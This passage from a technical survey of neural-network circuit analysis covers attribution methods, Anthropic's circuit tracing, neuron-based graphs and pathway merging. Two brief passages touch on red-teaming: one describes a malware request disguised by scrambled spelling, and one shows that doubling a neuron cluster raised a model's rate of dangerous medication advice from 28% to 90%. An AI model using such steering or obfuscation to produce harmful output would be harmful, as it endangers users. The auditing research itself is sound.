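which acts as an OR gate when x and y are each 0 or 1, since the output is 1 if either input is 1. Suppose both are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The ReLU's total is then −1, so its gate is shut, the gradient is 0, and EAP gives both inputs a score of 0. Yet changing both would lower the output from 1 to 0. ACDC does only a little better. It tests one input, sees no change and cuts it, then finds that the other has become essential and keeps it.

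Hanna and colleagues repair this with EAP-IG, which adds the integrated gradients that NeuronIntGrad also uses. They blend the two prompts' input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, and average the gradient over m points on the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one:

score(u → v) = (z′_u − z_u) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))

In this formula, e and e′ are the clean and corrupted embeddings, and k runs from 1 to m. With m = 5, the value that Hanna and colleagues use, x and y in the OR gate are both 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 at successive steps. The gradient is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the rest, so its average is 0.4 and each input gets a score of −0.4. With many more steps, each score would approach −0.5, and their sum would approach the true joint effect of −1.

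In the 18-path network, with (2, 1) as the clean input and (0, 2) as the corrupted one, the two methods compare with path patching as follows:

| Connection | Measured change in output | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → D | −3 | −6 | −1.2 |
| A → E | +2 | 0 | +2.4 |
| C → F | −2 | 0 | −1.6 |

EAP misses the connections to E and F because their gates are shut on the clean input. It also estimates twice the true effect on D, since the gradient doesn't reflect that D's activation stops falling at zero. EAP-IG finds all three connections but underestimates the effect on D by more than half, because it averages over five points where every activation has moved, and D's gate is shut at four of them.

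Averaging also lets EAP-IG use the KL divergence from the model's own prediction, because the gradient of that divergence isn't zero at the blended points. Plain EAP can't use it, because on the clean prompt the divergence is at its minimum, 0, so its gradient is zero. In tests on six tasks with GPT-2 small, circuits from EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for editing a model's knowledge, and gives saturation as the reason for not using plain EAP.

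Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the first factor of the score and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation:

score(n) = (n′ − n) · ρ_n

The coefficient ρ_n comes from a backward pass that holds some parts of the model fixed, including the divisors in the normalisation layers, which are a common source of saturation. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, (12, 5). One component supplies the 12, and a simplified normalisation layer divides the stream by its length, 13. The first entry becomes 12/13, or 0.92, and it falls to 0 if the corrupted prompt changes the 12 to 0. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.14, because raising the 12 slightly also raises the divisor. Holding the divisor at 13 gives the correct fall, 12 × 1/13 = 0.92.

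RelP isn't exact in general. If the corrupted value is 5 instead of 0, the true fall is 0.22, while the fixed divisor predicts 0.54 and the gradient 0.08. RelP also doesn't help with shut ReLU gates. If the gates stay fixed in the 18-path network, it gives the same scores as EAP and misses E and F. Its much closer agreement with patching in GPT-2 Large is probably because its rules were designed for the nonlinear parts of transformers.

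Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to trace subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. About 100 features from sparse autoencoders accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps.

### Routed sufficiency

We can't tell from a neuron's score which later component carries its effect. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) measured this for subject–verb agreement in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They compared sentence openings such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", which take "is" and "are" respectively. Their agreement gap, G, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "is" to that of "are". It should be positive for the first opening and negative for the second.

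A component's sufficiency is the share of this difference that the component can produce by itself. The researchers run the singular sentence, give the component its activation from the plural one, and calculate

Suff = (G_singular − G_patched) / (G_singular − G_plural)

A sufficiency of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it had the same effect as changing the subject. For example, if G is 3.48 for the singular sentence and −3.48 for the plural, a patch that lowers it to −2.29 has a sufficiency of 5.77 / 6.96, or 83%.

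Routed sufficiency then subtracts what remains when one later attention head, h, can't pass the change on:

RSuff(n → h) = Suff(n) − Suff(n, with h blocked)

The researchers block the head by holding the information it carries from the neuron's position to the verb's position at its original value. Suppose patching a neuron has a sufficiency of 0.6, which falls to 0.2 when they block the head. Then 0.4 passes through that head, and 0.2 takes other routes. For neurons after the head, they patch the head and restore the neuron instead.

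Yao and colleagues applied these measures to training checkpoints of Pythia-1b, a 16-layer language model. They ranked the neurons at the subject's position with RelP and counted how many of the top ones were needed for sufficiency and necessity to both reach at least 50%. Necessity is the share of the agreement gap that disappears when the neurons are set to their average activations. The head columns give the lower of each head's own necessity and sufficiency.

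| Training step | Subject neurons needed | Head 7, layer 15 | Head 7, layer 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 43% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 25% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 9% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 4% | 67% |

The model had already learned agreement at step 2,000, when it answered 99% of the test pairs correctly, and it answered 95% correctly at the end of training. In between, the number of neurons involved fell sharply, and the information shifted from the head in layer 15 to the one in layer 13. Routed sufficiency shows that neurons that had worked mainly through the first head came to work mainly through the second. The leading head also changed in six of ten training runs of a smaller model, Pythia-410m. A circuit traced at one stage of training may therefore be wrong for a later version of the model, even if its answers look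 the same.

For the final model, Yao and colleagues built a circuit of 18 neurons and the one head in layer 13. Its necessity was 78% and its sufficiency 83%. Using all the neurons in the same layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many, raised these only to 83% and 88%. The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, though it failed when an adverb came just before the verb. The researchers chose some of the neurons by hand. They don't present the circuit as the complete mechanism, since a second head and neurons at the preposition also carry information about number. They used RelP only to find candidates, which they then tested by intervention. This seems the right way to use it, since gradient-based scores can be far from the measured effects.

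### Cutting weights in image classifiers

Most of this work concerns language models, where a researcher can easily change one word and keep the rest. Matched pairs of photographs are harder to make. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, avoid the need for pairs by changing the network's weights instead of patching in activations from another image. For each node (a neuron or a channel) in the last hidden layer, they set its connection to the output for one class to zero and measure the change in that output over many images of the class. They then use a t-test to check whether the average change differs from zero at the 5% level. A node is critical if cutting its connection lowers the class's score, and harmful if cutting it raises the score. They then move back a layer, test each node by cutting all its connections to the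 critical nodes at once, and repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input.

The result hardly depended on how strongly Ahmad and colleagues weakened the connections. In 1,000 runs they multiplied the weights by factors between about 0.01 and 0.5, and 98% to 100% of the nodes they found appeared in every run. In four classifiers trained on ImageNet, masking less than 20% of a class's critical neurons made accuracy on that class collapse. Half of the critical neurons made up at most 3.8% of the network. Masking some of the harmful neurons improved accuracy on the class without retraining, so the researchers propose using the method to repair networks.

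The t-test makes these graphs less selective than they may seem. With enough images, even a tiny effect is statistically significant. And if a layer had 512 channels with no effect, a test at the 5% level would pick out about 26 of them, unless the researcher corrected for the number of tests. The repair also needs to be checked on the other classes, because a neuron that harms recognition of white wolves may be necessary for recognising malamutes.

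### Backup components

Every method in this section assumes that if a component matters, changing it will change the output. In GPT-2 small, this assumption failed for the most important heads in the IOI circuit. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads that had contributed little began copying the name, and one of the negative name movers began to favour the right answer. The researchers labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this.

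The MLP layers may be redundant in a similar way. Knocking out any single MLP layer after the first left the model able to do the task, but knocking out all of them together did not. Someone who tested them only one at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

Path patching is less exposed to this problem when it measures a head's direct effect on the output, because the other heads can't change in response. This is how the name movers first stood out. Routed sufficiency is more exposed. If a neuron's effect of 0.6 can pass in full through either of two heads, blocking either one alone still leaves 0.6, so the neuron seems to use neither. Yao and colleagues study two heads and reduce this risk by first blocking both at once to see whether a neuron uses either.

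Wang and colleagues looked for backups missing from their circuit by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model. If the circuit is complete, performance should fall equally in both. It did when the heads were chosen at random or by group, but a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the two, compared with the original logit difference of 3.56. The whole model therefore has ways of doing the task that the circuit lacks. A full check would have to cover every subset of the circuit, and 26 heads alone have about 67 million subsets.

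## Attribution graphs for language models

An attribution graph shows, for a single next token, which features were active and how much each contributed to later features and to the output. It needs only one prompt, whereas patching usually needs a second, carefully matched prompt and tests one component or connection at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They tested it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. Two months after *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free version for open-weight models.

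### The replacement model

Contributions don't simply add up in a transformer, because its MLP layers, attention patterns and normalisation layers are nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trace a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces the MLP layers. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active on each token. The largest one for Haiku has 30 million, with an average of 235 active.

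The 18-layer replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. These left out tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence. Errors also build up, since each layer receives input that is already slightly wrong. To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt:

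1. They run the original model on the prompt, store its attention patterns and hold them fixed.
2. They do the same with the divisors in the normalisation layers.
3. At every layer and position, they add back the transcoder's prediction error, which becomes an error node in the graph.

The local replacement model then reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly. Step 3 guarantees this match however good or bad the transcoder is. If the transcoder always predicted zero, the error nodes would simply contain the entire output of the MLP layers. The share of influence that comes from error nodes is a better measure of the transcoder's quality.

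### Nodes and edges

The graph has four kinds of node: the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the error nodes, and the scores (logits) of the most likely next tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

where a_s is the source's activation and w is a linear weight. The weight covers every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. On such a route, the vector that s writes travels along the residual stream or through attention heads with fixed patterns. Its match with the direction that t reads gives the route's weight.

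Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and an attention head at the last position gives the "Dallas" token an attention weight of 0.5. The head transforms the feature's vector, and the result has a dot product of 0.6 with the encoder vector of a "Texas" feature. If this is the only path between the two features, the edge weight is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2.

A feature's incoming edges add up to its value before the nonlinear function, JumpReLU, is applied. JumpReLU leaves this value unchanged above a threshold and sets it to zero below, so an active feature's activation is the sum of its incoming edges. One backward pass from a target computes all the edges into it, provided that no gradient flows through the MLP layers, the attention patterns or the normalisation divisors.

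Cross-layer transcoders shorten the paths in attribution graphs. On one prompt about capitals, the average path from a token to the output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for ordinary transcoders. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. However, the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other in turn. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph hides part of its mechanism.

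### Adding up influence over all routes

A feature can matter through many indirect routes, so its direct edge to the output isn't a good measure of its importance. To add up the routes, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the direct influences, A² the influences over two steps, A³ those over three, and so on. The total is

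B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)^−1 − I

where I is the identity matrix. The second form follows because multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I. The series ends after a finite number of terms, since edges only run forward and the graph has no loops.

An invented example graph has four nodes: the token "Dallas", an error node, a "Texas" feature and the score for "Austin". "Texas" receives 6 from the token and 2 from the error node. Dividing each input's absolute value by the sum of the absolute values gives 0.75 and 0.25. "Austin" receives 3 from "Texas", 1 from the token and −1 from the error node, which become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 in the same way.

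| Source | Direct influence on "Austin" (A) | Through "Texas" (A²) | Total (B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" token | 0.2 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Error node | 0.2 | 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 | 0.35 |
| "Texas" feature | 0.6 | – | 0.6 |

The token and the error node are the only starting points, so their totals add up to 1. Ameisen and colleagues call the token's share, 0.65, the replacement score. On one test prompt, this score was 0.61 with cross-layer transcoders and 0.37 with ordinary ones. If the graph includes several possible next tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the influences, weighted by each token's probability.

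Influence doesn't show whether a node raises or lowers the score. In the example, the error node subtracts 1 from the score directly and adds 2/8 × 3 = 0.75 through "Texas", so its net contribution is only −0.25. Its influence is still 0.35, because absolute values can't cancel. Influence is useful for finding nodes that take part in a computation, but working out what a node does requires the signed edges.

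### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. The pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for 80% of the total influence. It then recalculates the matrix for the remaining graph and scores each edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

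In the example, the three influences sum to 1.6. The token and "Texas" account for 1.25, or 78%. The published pseudocode drops the error node because including it would bring the share above 80%. The remaining edges score 0.75 (token to "Texas"), 0.75 ("Texas" to "Austin") and 0.25 (token to "Austin"). All three stay because the first two make up only 86% of the total.

The percentages are therefore only a rough guide to what pruning removes. The error node makes up 22% of the summed influence but 35% of the influence from the graph's starting points, because the sum counts the token's effect through "Texas" twice, once for each node.

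With these thresholds, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues measure the loss with a completeness score, the share of the important nodes' inputs that the graph accounts for. They count pruned nodes as errors. For a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the results were:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
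|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The thresholds are a compromise between completeness and what a person can read, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own choice arbitrary.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The model could find the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a similar sentence.

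The researchers computed the graph, labelled its features by examining texts that activate them, and grouped features with similar roles into supernodes. One path runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", a supernode that raises the score of the word "Austin". Another runs from "capital" to "say a capital" to "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that bypasses "Texas", so two-step reasoning and a direct association can both contribute to the answer.

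Lindsey and colleagues then tested these routes in the original model by inhibiting one group of features at a time, setting the features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model no longer answered with a capital.

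For a more specific test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because a memorised link between "Dallas" and "Austin" wouldn't produce the capital of California. Some swaps with places that aren't US states needed stronger activations.

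These tests are less independent of the graph than they appear. Each intervention covers a range of layers, and the researchers fix the MLP outputs within that range. They also fix the attention patterns. A direct effect, such as that of "Dallas" on "Texas", then follows almost automatically from how the graph was built, so the real test is whether the later effects and the model's answer change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues also chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Setting features to zero often changed too little, so they had to use negative activations. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

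Interventions on Haiku partly matched the predictions from its attribution graph for 36 + 59. The model calculates the last digit along one route and estimates the size of the answer along others. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 while keeping the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

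### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from these successes, so the Dallas example shows what the method can find rather than its typical result. Even in the successful cases, the graphs covered only a small part of what the model did.

Ameisen and colleagues also checked the graphs more systematically, on 20 prompts. When they removed features one at a time, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. When they disturbed the activations, the responses of the replacement model and the original one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The responses diverged over further layers, so short stretches of a graph are more reliable than long chains.

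The most serious omission is why attention heads attend where they do. The graph takes the attention patterns from the original run and shows only what information they moved between positions. For example, Haiku completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" if "Aunt Sally" appears earlier in the text. The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the heads found this word because it followed "Aunt".

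The same problem affects a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to features at option B, but not to anything that identifies 1945 as correct. Separate experiments found three features that seem to mark the correct option and affect the answer. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are essentially useless.

Explaining attention is harder because a head's score depends on pairs of features, one in the query and one in the key. With 235 active features per token, a single score could involve up to about 55,000 pairs. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automating attribution graphs, cites two later attempts to explain attention. Kamath and colleagues (2025) trace attention through interactions between features, and Shu and colleagues (2026) aim for a replacement model that includes attention. *ADAG*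 doesn't trace queries and keys.

Error nodes can also hide the mechanism. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request. The transcoder's training data probably contained little text scrambled this way.

Standard attribution graphs also leave out inactive features, even though their inactivity can determine the answer. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features, so explaining why the model answered a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing why the "can't answer" features were off. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, which required a matched pair of prompts that attribution graphs otherwise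 avoid.

Finally, features can be too specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a "say during" feature active on all of them, but found none. A graph for one prompt may therefore contain features that play no part in a nearly identical case.

### Graphs made from the model's own neurons

A graph made from the model's own neurons needs no transcoder and has no error nodes. Arora and colleagues trace these graphs with RelP, which changes only the backward pass. It uses the half rule and holds attention patterns and normalisation divisors fixed, as described earlier. It also treats σ(g) as a constant in Swish(g) = g × σ(g), where σ(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)).

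The earlier SwiGLU neuron with g = 2, u = 3 and an activation of about 5.3 shows why this helps. Ordinary activation times gradient assigns 5.3 to u and 6.5 to g, which add up to more than twice the activation. With σ(2) fixed at 0.88, both inputs get 5.3, and halving these values gives 2.65 each, so they add up to the activation. Likewise, in the whole model, the contributions in each layer of the residual stream add up to the output score.

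Arora and colleagues find edges by multiplying the source neuron's activation by the modified gradient of the target neuron. They block gradients through the MLP layers in between, so each edge measures only a direct effect. The result exactly accounts for the activations on this prompt, but it can mispredict the effects of an intervention because the real attention patterns and gates would change.

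One study compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model from Meta, on subject–verb agreement. The researchers set each node outside a circuit to that node's average activation and measured how much of the model's preference for the correct verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of this preference, and removing them from the full model eliminated nearly all of it. Circuits of autoencoder features needed a similar number of nodes.

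This result depends largely on where one reads the neurons. Arora and colleagues use the activations before the MLP layer's final linear step, which mixes them. Circuits built from the mixed outputs were about 100 times larger. This may be one reason neurons did poorly in earlier comparisons, such as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' on Pythia-70M.

When Arora and colleagues also removed edges, they needed to keep about 100,000 to reach 80% of the full model's performance, so even a circuit with a few hundred neurons can be much too complicated to read.

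It is less clear whether neurons do as well as cross-layer transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave better graphs than neurons did, but they selected neurons by the size of their activations. Arora and colleagues point out that this isn't a fair test of neurons ranked by contribution. Their own comparison doesn't settle the question either, because it used autoencoders instead of transcoders.

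Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their automatic trace found 257 neurons, and they picked 23 with relevant descriptions. These formed the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found. Changing the activations of five groups changed the model's top answer as expected, but changing those of the "state" group did not. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state. The researchers knew which groups to look for, but the result makes it less likely that the two-step route is an artefact of Anthropic's transcoder.

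ADAG automates the manual parts of this process by grouping the neurons and using language models to describe the groups. On the Dallas question, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Zeroing an automatically found "Dallas Texas" group lowered this to 52.7%. Zeroing a group for the first word of a capital made "Texas" the top answer, at 93.4%.

A harder test used a prompt in which the user complains about earlier "ridiculous" medical advice, has five pills left and has forgotten which to take next. Llama sometimes gives the dangerous advice to take all five. ADAG traced about 150 variants of the prompt, grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, and changed one cluster at a time while the model generated 50 replies. With no cluster changed, 28% of the replies were harmful.

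| Automatic label | Harmful replies, cluster set to zero | Harmful replies, cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters respond to the words "pills" and "ridiculous", and they behave as their labels suggest. An auditor can therefore test a specific explanation, that the complaint helps the jailbreak while the mention of pills triggers caution. The other two labels are misleading. Removing "medication safety deflection" stopped the harmful replies completely, although the label suggests it would make replies more dangerous. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled the number of harmful replies. Without the interventions, an auditor could have drawn the wrong conclusion from both labels.

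### Models that read or generate images

Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, extended attribution graphs to Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that takes text and images. A separate vision encoder turns each image into 256 tokens, which the language model processes along with the text. The researchers trained an ordinary transcoder for each of the language model's 34 MLP layers, using text, captioned photographs and questions about images.

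The researchers also had to allow edges in both directions in the graph, because Gemma's image tokens, unlike text tokens, can attend to one another in both directions. Image tokens have no words attached to serve as labels, so the researchers used attention rollout in the vision encoder to estimate which part of the picture each token represents. The resulting maps sometimes miss the relevant area. The graph begins after the vision encoder, so it can't show how the encoder recognised a shape.

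To test a graph, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars and the text "This is the planet". They suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those from a matching graph for Earth, and the output changed to Earth. This experiment resembles the Texas–California swap, but it is weaker evidence about Gemma because the researchers intervened in the version with transcoders, not the original model. They also judged the results by inspection instead of measuring a success rate.

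Image-generating diffusion models required larger changes. These models start from random noise and remove it over several steps, guided by a text prompt. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) studied FLUX.1[schnell] using four steps. Its early layers process text and images in separate streams that attend to each other. The researchers trained a transcoder for each stream in each layer and gave it the current step as an extra input. Without that input, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many features.

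A generated image also has no single output score to start from, so each graph explains one feature, such as one for cat eyes, at one position and one step. Mazur and colleagues merge the nodes for the same feature at different positions, which reduces a typical graph from about 10,000 nodes to 1,000. They then prune at the same 80% and 98% thresholds but keep all the error nodes. In graphs for image features, other features supply 46% of the target's value and error nodes supply 30%, so a large part of the value remains unexplained.

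The graphs changed greatly from step to step. Across 20 targets, the text stream supplied an average of 90% of the attribution at the first step and 5% at the last. An intervention confirmed this pattern: suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of images when done during the first two steps, but from none when done during the last two.

Mazur and colleagues also used the graphs to correct a common error, in which a prompt for "a white stop sign" produces a red one. The graph for a "red" image feature showed that text features for "stop sign" were activating it. They suppressed the red feature and three others on eight such prompts, and had an annotator label the images without knowing which method had produced them.

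| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
| Red feature and three that are often active with it | 77% | 22% |
| Red feature and three from its graph | 82% | 14% |

Using the graph to choose which features to suppress worked clearly better than suppressing the red feature alone. It scored only five points higher than the simpler method of choosing features that are often active together, which wasn't a statistically significant difference, though it destroyed fewer objects. It failed on a blue strawberry, where suppressing the features associated with red destroyed the strawberry in all 30 images.

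## Merging and comparing pathways

An effective path or an attribution graph describes how a network handled a single input. Researchers merge many of these pathways to describe how the network handles a whole class. They can then compare a new input's pathway with the merged pathway for its predicted class. If the two match poorly, the network may have misclassified the input.

### Class pathways as unions

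An effective path keeps the connections that supply a fixed share of each neuron's value, so it can be written as a list that marks each connection on or off. Qiu and colleagues take the union of these lists across all correctly classified training images of a class. The resulting class pathway contains every connection that is on for at least one of those images. The gates from Distillation Guided Routing (DGR) are harder to merge because they can take values other than on and off.

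Merging the paths of all the training images gives the network's overall path. With θ = 0.5, it contains the following share of the connections:

| Network | Connections on the overall path |
|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 13.8% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| AlexNet | 20.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% |
| Inception-v4 | 41.7% |

Most connections in each network are therefore not on any training image's effective path. They may still matter, since each effective path leaves out part of a neuron's input.

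A union also loses information about the individual paths. In the 18-path network, five of the six example inputs have a positive output. At θ = 0.5, two of them have the effective path x₁ → A → D and three have x₂ → B → E. The union contains both routes but doesn't record which is more common, and one mislabeled image could add a third route. A union can even contain routes that no input used. If one input had the path x₁ → B → D and another had x₂ → B → E, their union would also include x₁ → B → E.

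Qiu and colleagues compare two classes by calculating the Jaccard index of their connections. In LeNet the average is about 0.5. They call this path specialization and describe it as half common and half distinctive, but two pathways of the same size with an index of 0.5 share two-thirds of their connections. The digit 1 overlaps least with the other digits, with an average index of about 0.35, and 5 and 8 overlap most, at 0.6. The overlap between two random halves of the same class would be a useful baseline. If it were also near 0.5, the differences between classes might only reflect variation between images.

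In ResNet-50, the merged path grew quickly over the first 50 ImageNet classes and more slowly after that. Qiu and colleagues connect this to ImageNet's roughly 100 basic categories, but any union grows more slowly as it fills up.

### Abstract decision paths

Xie and colleagues keep track of how common each neuron is. They start from critical decision paths, which contain the most relevant neurons in each layer, and merge them in three steps:

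1. Within each predicted class, mark every neuron as on or off the path of each training image, and sort the images into k clusters with k-means.
2. Give each neuron a weight, the share of the cluster's images whose paths contain it.
3. Keep the neurons whose weight exceeds a threshold β. These form the cluster's abstract path.

In the 18-path network, A and D appear in the critical decision paths of two of the five positive inputs, and B and E appear in those of three. With a single cluster, A and D each have a weight of 0.4, so β = 0.5 would remove them and the route through them would be lost. With two clusters, each route gets its own abstract path. An AlexNet trained on house numbers showed the same effect. With β = 0.9, masking the abstract paths changed 51% of predictions when each class had one cluster and 90.5% when it had seven.

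In the twelve-layer CIFAR-10 network, the abstract paths contained only 5.4% of the neurons on average, compared with 20.9% for the paths of single images. Masking the abstract paths changed 98.2% of predictions, and masking all the other neurons changed only 1.6%. The 1.6% figure is less impressive than it looks because the predicted class determines which neurons remain, and these might produce that class for almost any image. Applying each mask to images of other classes would test this.

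Xie and colleagues also argue that the clusters reveal different decision logic within a class. On MNIST, the average similarity between two paths was 0.63 within a class and 0.71 within a cluster. Between clusters of the same class it was 0.38, about the same as between different classes. One cluster of fours contained digits that look like nines. The clusters probably differ greatly in size, since four equal clusters would give a class average of about 0.46. Most images of a digit probably share one large cluster, with rarer forms in the smaller clusters. In the ImageNet network, paths were no more similar within a cluster than within a class.

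### Measuring test coverage

Software testers often measure how much of a program their tests run. Xie and colleagues use abstract paths to define two similar measures for neural networks. Structure-based neuron path coverage (SNPC) compares each test image's critical decision path with every abstract path of its predicted class. It calculates the Jaccard index in each layer and sorts the results into m equal ranges, or buckets, between 0 and 1:

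SNPC = (number of buckets reached) / (n × k × L × m)

Here n is the number of classes, k the number of clusters per class and L the number of layers. Activation-based neuron path coverage (ANPC) uses the same formula with a different comparison. For each cluster, it finds the training image whose path is most similar to the test image's, then measures the distance between the two images' activations along the abstract path.

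Xie and colleagues use 200 buckets. Each image can reach at most one bucket per layer for each abstract path of its class, which is 1/2,000 of the total when there are ten classes. A hundred images can therefore score at most 5%, so scores are comparable only between test sets of the same size.

In one experiment, Xie and colleagues replaced between 1% and 10% of 1,000 test images with misclassified or adversarial ones. Both measures usually rose with the number of errors, and more steadily than older measures such as the share of neurons that the tests activate. The published graphs rescale each measure by its own range, so they show the direction of the change but not its size. The experiment also started with known errors and measured coverage, so it does not show whether choosing images for higher coverage uncovers more errors, which testers need to know.

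Xie and colleagues also checked whether coverage is higher when the predictions are spread more evenly over the classes. For SNPC, the correlation between coverage and evenness averaged 0.61 across four networks with 100 images per test set and 0.87 with 500. For ANPC, they report averages of 0.60 and 0.89, but their results for the individual networks average 0.30 and 0.49. With 100 images, each measure had a negative correlation on one network. They found that in some small test sets, most images received the same label but still followed varied paths.

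Part of this correlation follows from how coverage is defined. Each predicted class has its own buckets, so if a model with ten classes predicts the same class for every input in a test set, that test set can reach at most a tenth of the buckets.

### Supernodes

For attribution graphs, merging means grouping the features of one graph into supernodes such as "Texas" or "say a capital". Researchers usually do this by hand, looking at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the output words it promotes. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) cites an estimate of one to two hours per graph.

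Arora and colleagues argue that this evidence is too local because it focuses on the token where a feature is active. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Their system, ADAG, therefore gives each neuron an attribution profile for each prompt. The profile lists how much each prompt token contributed to the neuron's activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token.

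ADAG compares two neurons by calculating the cosine similarity of the input parts, s_in, and of the output parts, s_out. It replaces negative values with 0 and combines the two:

similarity = 2 × s_in × s_out / (s_in + s_out)

If two neurons respond to the same words (0.9) but have very different effects (0.1), their similarity is 0.18, not the 0.5 an ordinary average would give. If their effects are opposite, their similarity is 0. ADAG averages the similarity over the prompts in which both neurons appear, then uses spectral clustering to group similar neurons. The researchers choose the number of groups.

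This method almost never grouped neurons with completely opposite effects when it sorted neurons into 64 groups on questions about capitals. With ordinary k-means, 10% of the pairs within a group had completely opposite effects.

Language models then write descriptions of each group, and ADAG scores a description by how well another model can predict the group's profile from it. For eight groups that researchers had assembled by hand for the Dallas question, predictions from the automatic descriptions had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true input profiles, compared with 0.78 for a human expert's descriptions. For the output profiles, the averages were 0.81 for ADAG and 0.65 for the expert. ADAG had an advantage in this comparison because it wrote 20 descriptions per group and kept the one with the highest score.

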